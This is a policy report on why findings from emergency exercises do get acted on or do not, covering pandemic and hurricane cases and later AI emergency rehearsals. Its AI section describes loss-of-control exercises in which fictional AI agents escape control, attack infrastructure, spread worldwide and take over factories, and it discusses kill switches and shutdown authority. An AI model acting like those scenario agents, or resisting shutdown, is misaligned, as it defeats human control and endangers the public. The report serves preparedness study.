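Cygnus had shown that existing laws could obstruct an emergency response, and the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's work plan included drafting new ones. Government lawyers could do this without buying equipment or negotiating with care home companies, and the draft would stay usable for years with few updates. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later.

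Parts of the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 dealt with problems that participants in Exercise Cygnus had faced. The Act let regulators quickly register recently retired nurses and other health workers, and it simplified the paperwork after a death. It also relaxed some of councils' duties to assess and meet people's care needs, which saved staff time but added no carers.

The draft bill was less useful for stopping the virus from spreading, which Cygnus had not covered. Ministers instead imposed England's first lockdown through regulations under a 1984 public health law. The Commons passed the bill, which became the Coronavirus Act, in one day, so MPs had little chance to find problems in it. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges brought under the Act's powers over potentially infectious people and found that all of them were incorrect.

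According to National Health Executive, a trade magazine, the government's 2026 pandemic strategy includes a plan to have a broader draft ready, an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with legal options for different pathogens. If ministers publish the draft before an emergency, MPs and lawyers will have more than a day to examine it.

### A few beds for dangerous diseases

In the March 2015 exercise on Ebola, specialist centres in England were confident they could treat one patient but ran into serious difficulties with several. NHS England and Public Health England then set up a programme for "high consequence infectious diseases", which are often deadly, can spread in hospitals and are hard to treat. The two agencies chose specialist hospitals and agreed on how to move patients to them and protect the staff.

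The exercise was only one reason. The Royal Free Hospital in London had already treated British health workers who caught Ebola in West Africa, so such patients were not hypothetical. The programme also gave the work to hospitals that already had infectious disease specialists.

The specialist units worked for the emergencies they were designed for. In 2018, they treated the traveller with MERS and the first people in the UK known to have mpox (then called monkeypox). At the end of January 2020, the unit in Newcastle took in the country's first two Covid-19 patients.

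But the network had only a few beds at each of a handful of hospitals. By mid-March there were far more patients than it could take, and on 19 March the government stopped classifying Covid-19 as a high consequence infectious disease, citing the availability of a test and better information about the death rate. Officials had fixed the problem found in 2015, which was how to handle several patients rather than one, but they had not tried to prepare for several thousand.

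### South Korea's two weeks

South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak killed 38 people. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where the virus was spreading, which angered the public.

Within about a year, South Korea had changed its laws and institutions. Investigators gained the power to obtain the phone location and card payment records of infected people. The head of the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) rose to the rank of vice-minister. The government also hired more outbreak investigators, paid for more isolation rooms and created a fast way to approve new tests in an emergency.

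On 17 December 2019, about two dozen specialists took part in a tabletop exercise on an unknown pneumonia. In the scenario, a South Korean family fell ill after a trip to China, and the disease spread to colleagues and medical staff. Reuters (2020), in *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*, reported that KCDC experts worked out how to identify the pathogen and test for it. China reported the cluster in Wuhan two weeks after the exercise.

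South Korea confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, health officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests, promising quick approval. They approved the first test on 4 February. Fewer than 1,000 people in South Korea had died of Covid-19 by the end of 2020, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK, whose population is about 30% larger.

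The exercise can explain only a little of that difference. South Koreans took up masks early, and the government isolated patients and quarantined their contacts on a scale Britain never attempted. Officials also published patients' movements in such detail that others could sometimes identify them, and the country's human rights commission objected.

Timing alone probably doesn't explain why Event 201 and Crimson Contagion had so little effect, because the December exercise took place only two weeks before the news from Wuhan and was still useful. Its participants worked for the agency that would develop the test, and they already had laboratories and a legal route to approval. They needed a method, which they could produce in days. The American exercises, by contrast, had exposed a need for money, factories and agreements between departments.

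### Turning the motorways around

Hundreds of thousands of people tried to leave the New Orleans area before Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, and some sat in traffic for 12 hours or more. The storm then turned east. Louisiana's state police and Department of Transportation and Development spent the next months revising the plan for "contraflow", in which all the lanes of a motorway carry traffic away from the coast.

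Under the new plan, the most exposed coastal areas would leave 50 hours before the storm's winds arrived, less exposed areas at 40 hours and the rest of New Orleans at 30. Engineers changed the places where cars joined the reversed lanes because these had caused some of the worst jams. Mississippi agreed to let the reversed lanes continue across the state line, and officials distributed maps of the routes.

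They used the plan 11 months after Ivan. Contraflow ran for about 25 hours before Katrina, and the jams were much shorter.

The same transport department was responsible for finding buses under the state's April 2005 emergency plan, and it did almost nothing about it. Comparing its work on roads and buses is useful because the organisation, the year and the hurricane were the same. The department ran the roads and had engineers who understood them, but it had no buses or bus drivers. Motorists had also just experienced the traffic failure and could complain about it, while nobody had yet spent days on an overpass waiting for a bus.

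### What the successful cases had

| Case | What prompted the change | Who could make it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pandemic bill | Exercise Cygnus | Government lawyers, then Parliament | Most of the law used for lockdown |
| UK dangerous diseases programme | Ebola exercise and real patients | NHS England and Public Health England | Large outbreaks |
| South Korean reforms | MERS outbreak, then a 2019 exercise | National government and KCDC | Strong protection for patients' privacy |
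| Louisiana contraflow | Hurricane Ivan | State police and transport department, with Mississippi | People without cars |

In all four cases, the organisation that had to make the change controlled most of what it needed. This fits the best-supported explanation for the failures, but that explanation is incomplete, because Britain's health department also had the authority to assign the actions from Exercise Alice and left the column for assignments blank.

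The tasks were also easy to define because they had clear end points, such as a drafted bill or a redesigned junction, whereas "Examine the possibility of expanding social care" does not.

Among the four cases, only South Korea paid for a large increase in national capacity, and it did so after 38 deaths. No exercise in these cases was enough by itself to get a government to spend heavily on something it had previously refused to buy. Four cases chosen because they went well cannot prove that this never happens, but they give no reason to expect it.

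### Better teams and closed gaps

Researchers have studied debriefs, the discussions teams hold after a task, much more thoroughly than what governments do with exercise reports. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups.

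Average scores were 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than without one. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a typical person who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those who had none.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief) and Factors That Influence Its Effectiveness*, Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a slightly larger effect, 0.79, across 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. On the same assumptions, the typical person with a debrief would outperform about 79% of those without one.

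These are large effects for a conversation that may take less than an hour, but the studies mostly measured how well people did a similar task soon afterwards. Discussing its mistakes can help a flight crew do better on its next simulator run, but discussion alone could not fix the shortage of spare social care places that officials discovered in Cygnus.

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017), a review of existing studies, found that participants generally knew more and felt more confident after an exercise. The review found much less evidence on whether their organisations later fixed the problems the exercise exposed or responded better to a real emergency.

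The debrief results therefore support repeating part of an exercise. In Cygnus, the communities department struggled to combine reports from eight local groups. If its staff had discussed what went wrong and tried again the next week, they would probably have done better. But a second attempt would not fix a shortage of beds, which needs money and someone responsible for solving it.

### Twenty years of tracking in the United States

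After Katrina, Congress tried to make agencies act on their findings. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 required FEMA to run a "remedial action management program" to collect lessons from exercises and real disasters, track whether agencies completed corrective actions and look for recurring problems. Britain had no equivalent law at the time of Cygnus.

The requirement did not guarantee follow-up. GAO reported in *National Preparedness* (2020) that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters since January 2017 and, 14 years after the law, still lacked a formal way to track the resulting corrective actions across its offices.

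Follow-up was also weak because many problems involved several departments, while each department followed up its own exercises. GAO's 2021 biodefence report, which counted 74 exercises, found that agencies did not routinely work together to monitor the results and identify root causes. HHS and FEMA could each record that they needed clearer arrangements with the other, without anyone being responsible for those arrangements.

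GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2022 and kept it there in the February 2025 edition. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving state and local governments a larger role in preparedness. FEMA's workforce shrank by nearly a tenth in the first five months of 2025, according to GAO. States can fix their own telephone lists and request forms but cannot decide whether HHS or FEMA leads a national response.

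FEMA has maintained its standard forms for after-action reports better than its staffing. A form with a space for an owner and a deadline would have improved on the report from Exercise Alice, but it helps much less when the owner has no budget.

### The UK Inquiry's deadlines

In July 2024, Hallett recommended a stricter system for Britain. Three of the ten recommendations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* concern exercises and what should follow them:

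- Recommendation 6 is for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It should cover every stage, from the initial outbreak to several waves over a number of years.
- Recommendation 7 applies to all civil emergency exercises. Governments should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, stating who will take each step. They should keep these documents in one online archive for everyone involved in emergency planning.
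- Recommendation 8 is for a published report to each of the UK's legislatures at least every three years. It should list the main risks, which recommendations the government has accepted or rejected, the timetable for the accepted ones and the progress so far.

These rules address the failures that followed Cygnus and Alice. Public Health England took nine months to sign the Cygnus report, the public waited four years for it, and nobody filled in the names for Alice.

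Recommendation 8 also includes a cost–benefit analysis of accepting each risk compared with acting on it. This may be its most useful part, because ministers who decided not to pay for thousands of spare laboratory staff, perhaps for good reasons, would have to explain why in public. Councils and hospitals would then know not to count on those staff.

The government accepted much of this in January 2025 but loosened the timetable. In a progress update that July, the UK Government (2025) promised to publish findings from all "Tier 1" exercises, which are large national exercises with local participants, unless there was a good reason not to, such as national security. It said reports might take up to 12 months, compared with the Inquiry's limit of three. Officials were still working out how to build the shared archive.

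Evaluating an exercise with thousands of participants may realistically take a year. HHS took about five months to finish its Crimson Contagion report, and the extra time improved some of the findings. But officials can begin work before the full report is ready. They could publish a short list of urgent actions, and who is responsible for each, while the evaluation continues.

### Exercise Pegasus

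Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was the first big test of the new rules and the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Organisers prepared for it with a tabletop exercise called Solaris. According to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, the 17 local resilience forums that took part in Solaris complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Local groups had raised similar problems in Cygnus.

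The health department led Pegasus, and the UK Health Security Agency helped deliver it. Every government department was due to take part, along with the devolved governments and representatives of local resilience forums, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025).

Pegasus simulated the spread of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three main exercise days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, according to a later statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). They covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it and ways to limit the damage once it had spread. Cygnus had begun in week seven of its simulated pandemic, so Pegasus gave officials practice at containment that they had lacked before Covid-19. Officials also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

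Baroness Anderson, the government's spokeswoman, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that 6,000 professionals had taken part in each phase (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Organisers had also held 16 focus groups and four population surveys, involving 2,000 members of the public. Players at Cygnus had relied on untested assumptions about how the public would behave.

Baroness Finn, a Conservative, objected that a real pandemic is relentless, while Pegasus took place on separate days, weeks apart. Anderson replied that part of the aim was to make sure that people knew one another and that the right processes existed. Finn was right that such an exercise cannot show how exhausted staff would perform in the fourth month. But the breaks may have helped, because the research on debriefs suggests that teams could use three weeks to discuss their mistakes and do better on the next exercise day.

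Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat and a vice-president of the Local Government Association, said local resilience forums had reported that Pegasus made their roles clearer, but that they lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. He asked for funding over several years. Anderson pointed to £460 million for health and a trial scheme to strengthen the forums. She hoped that decisions on "any further issues around funding" would follow, but did not promise the multi-year funding he wanted.

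### What followed Pegasus

The UK Government used early findings from Pegasus in its new *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published on 25 March 2026. The strategy replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which participants in Cygnus had found out of date almost ten years earlier. Ministers said the new strategy was supported by about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The planned work includes larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment, and mass testing and contact tracing services that can expand quickly.

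This is a better start than Cygnus had. The strategy came out less than five months after the third exercise day, with funding and a programme of work running to 2030. But the UK Government states that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out operational roles and responsibilities, which Cygnus's unfinished "concept of operations" was supposed to do. Officials have been writing separate response plans that may fill this gap, including one for respiratory diseases that was due in summer 2025.

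The full report on Pegasus is much later than the Inquiry wanted. In July 2026, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) still gave winter 2026 as the target.

| Document | Deadline, counted from 30 October 2025 | What the government did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise report, under the Inquiry's rule | 30 January 2026 | Early findings used in the March strategy |
| Action plan, under the Inquiry's rule | 30 April 2026 | Strategy published on 25 March 2026 |
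| Exercise report, under the government's own limit | 30 October 2026 | Full report promised for winter 2026 |

Even a report published on 1 December 2026 would arrive 13 months after the third exercise day. The government could argue that the exercise ended only with the recovery phase, which it had planned for summer 2026, and that the deadline should be counted from then. But an organiser could then postpone every deadline by adding a late phase. Publishing a report on each phase would be simpler.

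The March strategy could count as an action plan because it arrived within six months. But without the full findings, readers cannot check which problems from the exercise it addresses.

The government also plans a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, though not all of them will be about pandemics. UK Defence Journal reports that the 2027 exercise will test how the country would cope with international hostilities that affect it at home. To meet recommendation 6, the four governments will need another pandemic exercise by autumn 2028. A yearly programme may also create a new difficulty if the same small teams have to organise the next exercise while still fixing the problems from the last one.

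### When is a recommendation closed?

In November 2025, the government launched a dashboard where anyone can look up its responses to the Inquiry's recommendations, check the latest progress and download the data. By contrast, when Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, he would have had to ask officials how the Cygnus work was going, and the public could not have asked because it did not know about the findings.

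The dashboard marks each recommendation either "open", meaning that work is under way, or "closed", meaning that the government has fully implemented it, according to its user guide, the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025). It has no separate category for work that officials have finished but not tested.

Recommendation 8 shows why the definition matters. The government had marked it closed by July 2025, after ministers gave Parliament an annual statement on risk and resilience, which is more frequent than the Inquiry asked for. But the explanation in the July update does not mention the cost–benefit analysis or a timetable for each accepted recommendation, the two parts that would have forced ministers to be specific.

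Scotland has designed a more demanding way to record lessons. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) describes a "Lessons Matrix" with separate stages for lessons identified, lessons put into policy and practice, and lessons integrated, with evidence of a change or benefit. It was due to go live in early 2026. Officials also planned a "cold case" review of old debriefing reports to check whether anyone had finished the work. If the review includes Scotland's eight uncompleted Cygnus recommendations, it could show whether the pandemic response dealt with them or they were simply dropped.

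Scotland has also been quick to close recommendations. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) update for July 2026 lists six of the nine that apply to Scotland as delivered and closed. By then, Scotland had submitted a closing report on recommendation 6, which calls for a pandemic exercise every three years, after a single exercise whose full findings had not been published. One exercise is a reasonable start, but it is too early to know whether the three-year cycle will continue.

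Hallett wanted an independent statutory body on civil emergencies to make these judgements. It would assess preparedness across the UK and advise on the capacity the country needed. In *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Markson (2025) reported that Hallett called this proposal, recommendation 10, her most important. Ministers declined to create the body, saying that the National Audit Office and others already scrutinise them.

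They chose panels of outside experts instead. The panels will examine plans for one major risk at a time, interview officials and make recommendations. The government has promised to publish the recommendations with an account of what it did in response. The panels could find a problem like the unmeasured capacity of social care if they ask care homes as well as officials. But the Cabinet Office must convene the panels, and an urgent crisis could interrupt their work, as Operation Yellowhammer interrupted the Readiness Board's. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels were supposed to begin work in April 2026, but in July the department still described the pilot as preparation for launching the full programme.

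## What have rehearsals of AI emergencies found so far?

Since 2024, officials and companies in North America and Europe have talked through a series of fictional AI emergencies. In some of them, participants wanted to shut down computer-controlled systems across the country. But as of early December 2026, no public account describes an exercise in which participants ordered an AI halt, carried it out and then worked without the stopped systems.

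### A playbook for AI incidents

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks and essential services, organised it. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that more than 50 experts from governments and companies met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

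CISA then drafted a playbook for sharing information and collaborating in such an incident. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested it at a second tabletop exercise. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* concern information sharing and response plans, and do not mention stopping an AI system. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

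This was a sensible sequence, and Hurricane Pam's planners never got as far as the test.

### Loss of control

In 2025, two American organisations rehearsed a more extreme emergency, loss of control, in which no one controls an AI system and regaining control is hard or impossible.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation in Washington on 8 April, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium. According to its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, then hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others.

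RAND, a research organisation, ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times in two months, starting that spring. In the exercise's scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and at first did not know who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

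Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, which made it easier to recruit senior people. Even so, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. The fourth run, with 11 officials and no analysts, is the best guide to how a government might react.

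RAND's European branch later worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, their government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) explain in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the government had publicly backed.

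Halfway through the exercise, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they could not control copies of the second model. An AI halt would have the same problem if it relied on orders to a few companies.

### Working without AI

A halt would also affect people who had done nothing wrong, such as hospital managers who use an AI service to plan shifts. The Global Resilience Federation, which helps organisations share information about threats, designed an exercise that comes closer to addressing this problem.

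"AI Interrupted" was scheduled for 24 June 2026 as a free three-hour online tabletop exercise for managers in cybersecurity, risk, AI and operations. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026), a law firm's event notice, lists the same exercise for 2 April, so the organisers either ran it twice or moved it. Participants were to identify where they depended on AI and test their "minimum viable service levels", according to the Global Resilience Federation's *AI Interrupted*. For a hospital, this might mean keeping emergency surgery going while postponing routine appointments.

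The announcement covers AI misuse as well as failure, so participants may have spent only part of the morning on coping without AI. The results do not appear to be public.

### What the AI companies rehearse

AI companies also hold exercises in private. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

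Curi describes this planning as focused mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress", because executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI told her that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, but it did not say whether staff practise stopping the company's own models. Anthropic declined to comment.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that news media treat scenarios like these as evidence of the threat. He sees the same pattern in thirty years of American debate about cyberattacks, in which experts describe a catastrophe and others take their worry as proof that it is likely. He is right that a scenario cannot show how likely a disaster is. But an exercise can show that a company has no way to reach the right official at night, which would be worth fixing even if the forecast were wrong.

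### Talking about a shutdown

Robot Insurgency came closest to an AI halt. In all four runs, participants tried to shut down systems that the AI agents might have infected. They doubted the United States could do this on a large scale and wanted a way to stop the riskiest systems without stopping everything.

Their doubts were reasonable, but the exercise could not test them because it ended with advice to the president. In a functional exercise, someone would have to send the order to a data centre, where staff would have to check that it was genuine, find the right machines and warn their customers. If the organisers also asked a few customers to work without the service for an afternoon, they would learn something about both carrying out a halt and coping with one.

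In a tabletop exercise, a participant can simply declare that the power is off, but actually shutting down a data centre could be much harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

In autumn 2026, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, experts were still discussing more basic questions about what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. In November, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explained to policymakers how such a switch might work at different levels, and noted that emergency shutdown systems are already standard in refineries and chemical plants.

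### Who decides, and when

Robot Insurgency revealed little about who has the authority to order a shutdown. Smith and colleagues list seven issues on which participants' decisions depended, including which systems to shut down and how, but not who had the right to do it. RAND had set up the exercise as a meeting to advise a president, so participants could leave that question to someone else.

Better evidence comes from a legal and practical analysis by Colgan and colleagues. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They also found that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

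A functional exercise might expose confusion over authority, as Crimson Contagion did with HHS and FEMA. A tabletop exercise in which fourteen people each play a cabinet member is less likely to reveal that two departments both think they are in charge.

The European officials had trouble deciding when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues found that, without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that no clear thresholds existed for treating a loss of control as an emergency. The two RAND reports share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but the officials in the exercises were describing a problem they had just experienced.

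### Finding out what is happening

The response to Robot Insurgency depended on who was behind the attack. Participants thought an attack by China would be an act of war. If terrorists were responsible, participants would want China in a coalition against them, and if an AI system was responsible, they would need China's help within days to stop it spreading. It would be very hard to prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it in the same week.

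RAND had deliberately left out the attacker's identity, so participants unsurprisingly wanted to know it. The conflict between their responses is more informative, because it means a wrong guess about the attacker could make the right response impossible. Participants also identified steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

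None of these exercises measured how long detection would take. The script for Robot Insurgency gave participants their answer after a fictional week. Participants pointed out that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. Somani and colleagues found a similar weakness in normal times, when AI developers do most of the monitoring and outsiders check little of it.

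### Exposure and dependence

Participants in Robot Insurgency did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted estimates of the harm their own emergency measures would do. Officials in Europe had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first.

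These findings are mostly about exposure to attack, which is different from dependence on AI. A bank could have excellent defences and still be unable to process loans if an AI service stopped. A stated aim of AI Interrupted was to find this kind of dependence. Without knowing about it, an official ordering a halt would not know which other services would stop.

### Companies, ministries and allies

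The government would need companies' help to stop most of the systems in Robot Insurgency, because companies make, sell and run them. Some of those companies are abroad. Participants were unsure how to coordinate a shutdown with so many firms, and some suggested building off switches into the machines. Participants also expected to need AI companies' experts to analyse the attack.

The European officials had to rely on what FlowGPT's developer chose to tell them about its risks. RAND's designers had put this problem in the scenario, so the exercise does not prove that every government is equally dependent on developers. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

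Governments also struggled to coordinate among themselves. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a NATO exercise with simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. Participants joined from Poland or their home countries and had trouble coordinating across time zones. An observer said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

Participants in several exercises also lacked a plan. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual," said Peter Huang, who attended IST's simulation. He doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered every possible threat. But even an incomplete one could list whom to call and who may order a stop. RAND's participants wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

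### Who owns the findings?

The purposes in this table are judgements based on what each organiser wanted and did with the results.

| Exercise | Date | Purpose | Owner of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's two tabletops | June 2024 and later that year | Writing a plan, then testing the draft | CISA, for the playbook |
| IST's simulation | 8 April 2025 | Educating and persuading leaders | IST, for its own research |
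| Robot Insurgency | Spring 2025 | Early work towards writing a plan | No one in government; RAND, for further exercises |
| RAND's European exercises | Published July 2026 | Educating and persuading leaders | None named |
| AI Interrupted | Scheduled for 24 June 2026 | Testing participants' own plans | Each organisation, for its own gaps |
| AI companies' private exercises | Reported October 2026 | Preparing companies and persuading leaders | The companies |

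CISA's exercises had the clearest government owner. The agency produced a playbook and promised to update it regularly, but has since lost staff. By October 2026 it was rebuilding and had set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). CISA was also not on the White House's AI task force, and experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

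RAND has no power to build a shutdown system or make a department write a plan. Smith and colleagues published their findings on 22 October 2025, around the date of the fictional attack. They proposed running the scenario again with some of the gaps closed, for example by letting participants trace the attack quickly. Rerunning it would be a cheap way to learn which improvements are worth paying for. They also suggested giving participants a ready-made playbook to criticise.

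RAND has continued the series with other scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, involving 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Rich Girven, a co-author, has said that RAND will eventually combine the findings into practical recommendations, which someone in government would still have to adopt.

IST said its simulation would inform research on loss of control. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report on warning signs. Tkeshelashvili had hosted the simulation, so the report is probably part of that research.

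Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise on AI scenarios in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately. The Privy Council Office was better placed than a think tank to take the findings to ministers.

### Proposals for regular practice

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues recommended that AI developers write clear escalation protocols, setting out when to raise the alarm and whom to tell, and test them in regular exercises. This would give the job to companies that control their own models and could fix many of the problems they find. But a developer cannot tell whether its staff raised the alarm too late until it has decided what counts as an emergency.

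*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of emergency stop. One is a "circuit breaker", which is automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that pause stock trading when prices fall too fast. The other is a series of increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from more senior people than the last.

Shutting down one site would need a different rehearsal from shutting down a country's networks. A company could trip a circuit breaker at one site on a quiet night and see what stopped. Nobody would shut down a country's networks for practice, but officials could rehearse the approvals in real time and measure how long they took.

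Gruetzemacher also wants recovery after an incident to include learning how to respond better next time. Exercises could provide some of those lessons before the first serious incident. He argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable. An exercise like AI Interrupted could help show whether it would be, provided the participants share their results with those leaders.

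## How could findings from an AI halt rehearsal be acted on?

Most AI exercises so far have ended with a list of gaps that nobody had to close. A halt rehearsal could easily end the same way, because its organisers are unlikely to control the data centres, software contracts or hospital staff involved. They have the most influence beforehand, while companies and agencies are still deciding whether to take part and might accept conditions.

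### What to settle before the exercise

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government hold regular AI emergency drills, update its plans to address the limitations they exposed, and make departments' responsibilities clearer. The missing buses in Katrina are a reason to settle responsibility first. Each organisation that joins a halt rehearsal would name one executive to answer for its findings, someone who can sign contracts and reassign staff. If an organisation can't name anyone, the organiser has found a serious gap without running the rehearsal. Some gaps will lie between organisations, such as a cloud company and its customers, so a governor or minister would also have to choose someone to settle disputes over who must act.

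The executive needs money that is already available, since even $15,000 in travel costs stalled Pam's follow-up. An organiser could reserve a quarter of the exercise's budget for fixes. That would not pay for something as expensive as a spare data centre, so for gaps of that size the owner would have to either request the money or announce that the organisation accepts the risk, by a fixed date. The announcement would let everyone who depends on the organisation make other arrangements.

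The organiser can publish deadlines for responding to the findings before anyone knows what they will be. Two weeks is enough to list urgent fixes and assign an owner to each, and three months should be enough for a full report. After that, a public table updated every quarter would show which findings remain open.

In an emergency, ministers will redeploy the staff working on a rehearsal's findings even if the rules forbid it, and sometimes they will be right to. A workable rule would let them pause the work for 60 days at a time, provided that a named minister signs each extension and lists the findings not yet acted on. Britain's Pandemic Flu Readiness Board did not meet for a year, which would have required about six signatures under this rule.

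A finding should close only when someone other than its owner repeats the part of the exercise that failed and the result meets a target set in advance. Different staff should take part the second time, to check that the knowledge has spread beyond a few people. A manual or a signed contract would count as progress but would not close the finding. Under this rule, officials could not have marked the hospital surge lesson from Cygnus complete, as they did, after writing two briefing papers.

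### A worked example: 36 hours to write a schedule

The following case is invented, including all its figures.

A network of six hospitals in Illinois uses an AI service to schedule nurses, operating theatres and beds. During a state halt rehearsal, controllers tell the network to act as if the service has stopped. The service keeps running so that patients are not at risk, while a separate team tries to schedule the next 48 hours by hand. The team is supposed to finish the schedule within eight hours but takes 36.

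Nurses work 12-hour shifts, and ward managers had printed the schedule for only the current shift. In a real halt, the next two shifts would have started without a schedule. Evaluators find that the team spent 20 hours working out which nurses were qualified for which wards, because only the vendor's system held up-to-date records. The team lost another 10 hours because only four people in the network had ever built a schedule by hand, and the scheduling itself took six.

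The evaluators write that by 30 September all six hospitals must be able to produce a usable 48-hour schedule within eight hours of losing the AI service. A schedule is usable if it gives every ward enough qualified nurses and assigns nobody to two places at once. If the evaluators had only recommended that the network "review its manual scheduling", a single meeting would have satisfied the recommendation.

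The owner is the chief operating officer, who controls the vendor's contract and the schedulers and set aside $100,000 before the exercise. The vendor charges $40,000 a year to send the hospitals a copy of the staff records every night. Training 24 schedulers for 16 hours each, at $50 an hour, costs $19,200. Two retests, each with 30 staff for eight hours, cost $24,000. The total is $83,200.

The vendor resists because hospitals that hold their own records can switch to a competitor more easily. It agrees in return for a one-year contract extension, and the nightly copies start in June. In July, a heatwave fills the emergency departments and the chief operating officer pauses the training. It resumes in September because of the 60-day limit on pauses, too late to meet the deadline. At the first retest, in October, a new team takes 11 hours because night staff at two hospitals cannot open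 the files. The network fixes that, and in November a third team finishes in seven hours.

Findings from the earlier exercises stopped at different points along this path.

| Step | In the invented example | An earlier finding that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Report the finding | Executives have the 36-hour figure within two weeks | Crimson Contagion: HHS had not issued its final report when Covid-19 appeared |
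| Recommend a specific change | Eight hours, at six hospitals, by 30 September | Cygnus: officials were to examine "the possibility" of expanding social care |
| Name an owner | The chief operating officer | Pam: "Local/State/Federal" were to supply the buses |
| Provide the money | $100,000 set aside beforehand | Crimson Contagion: HHS had to wait for Congress |
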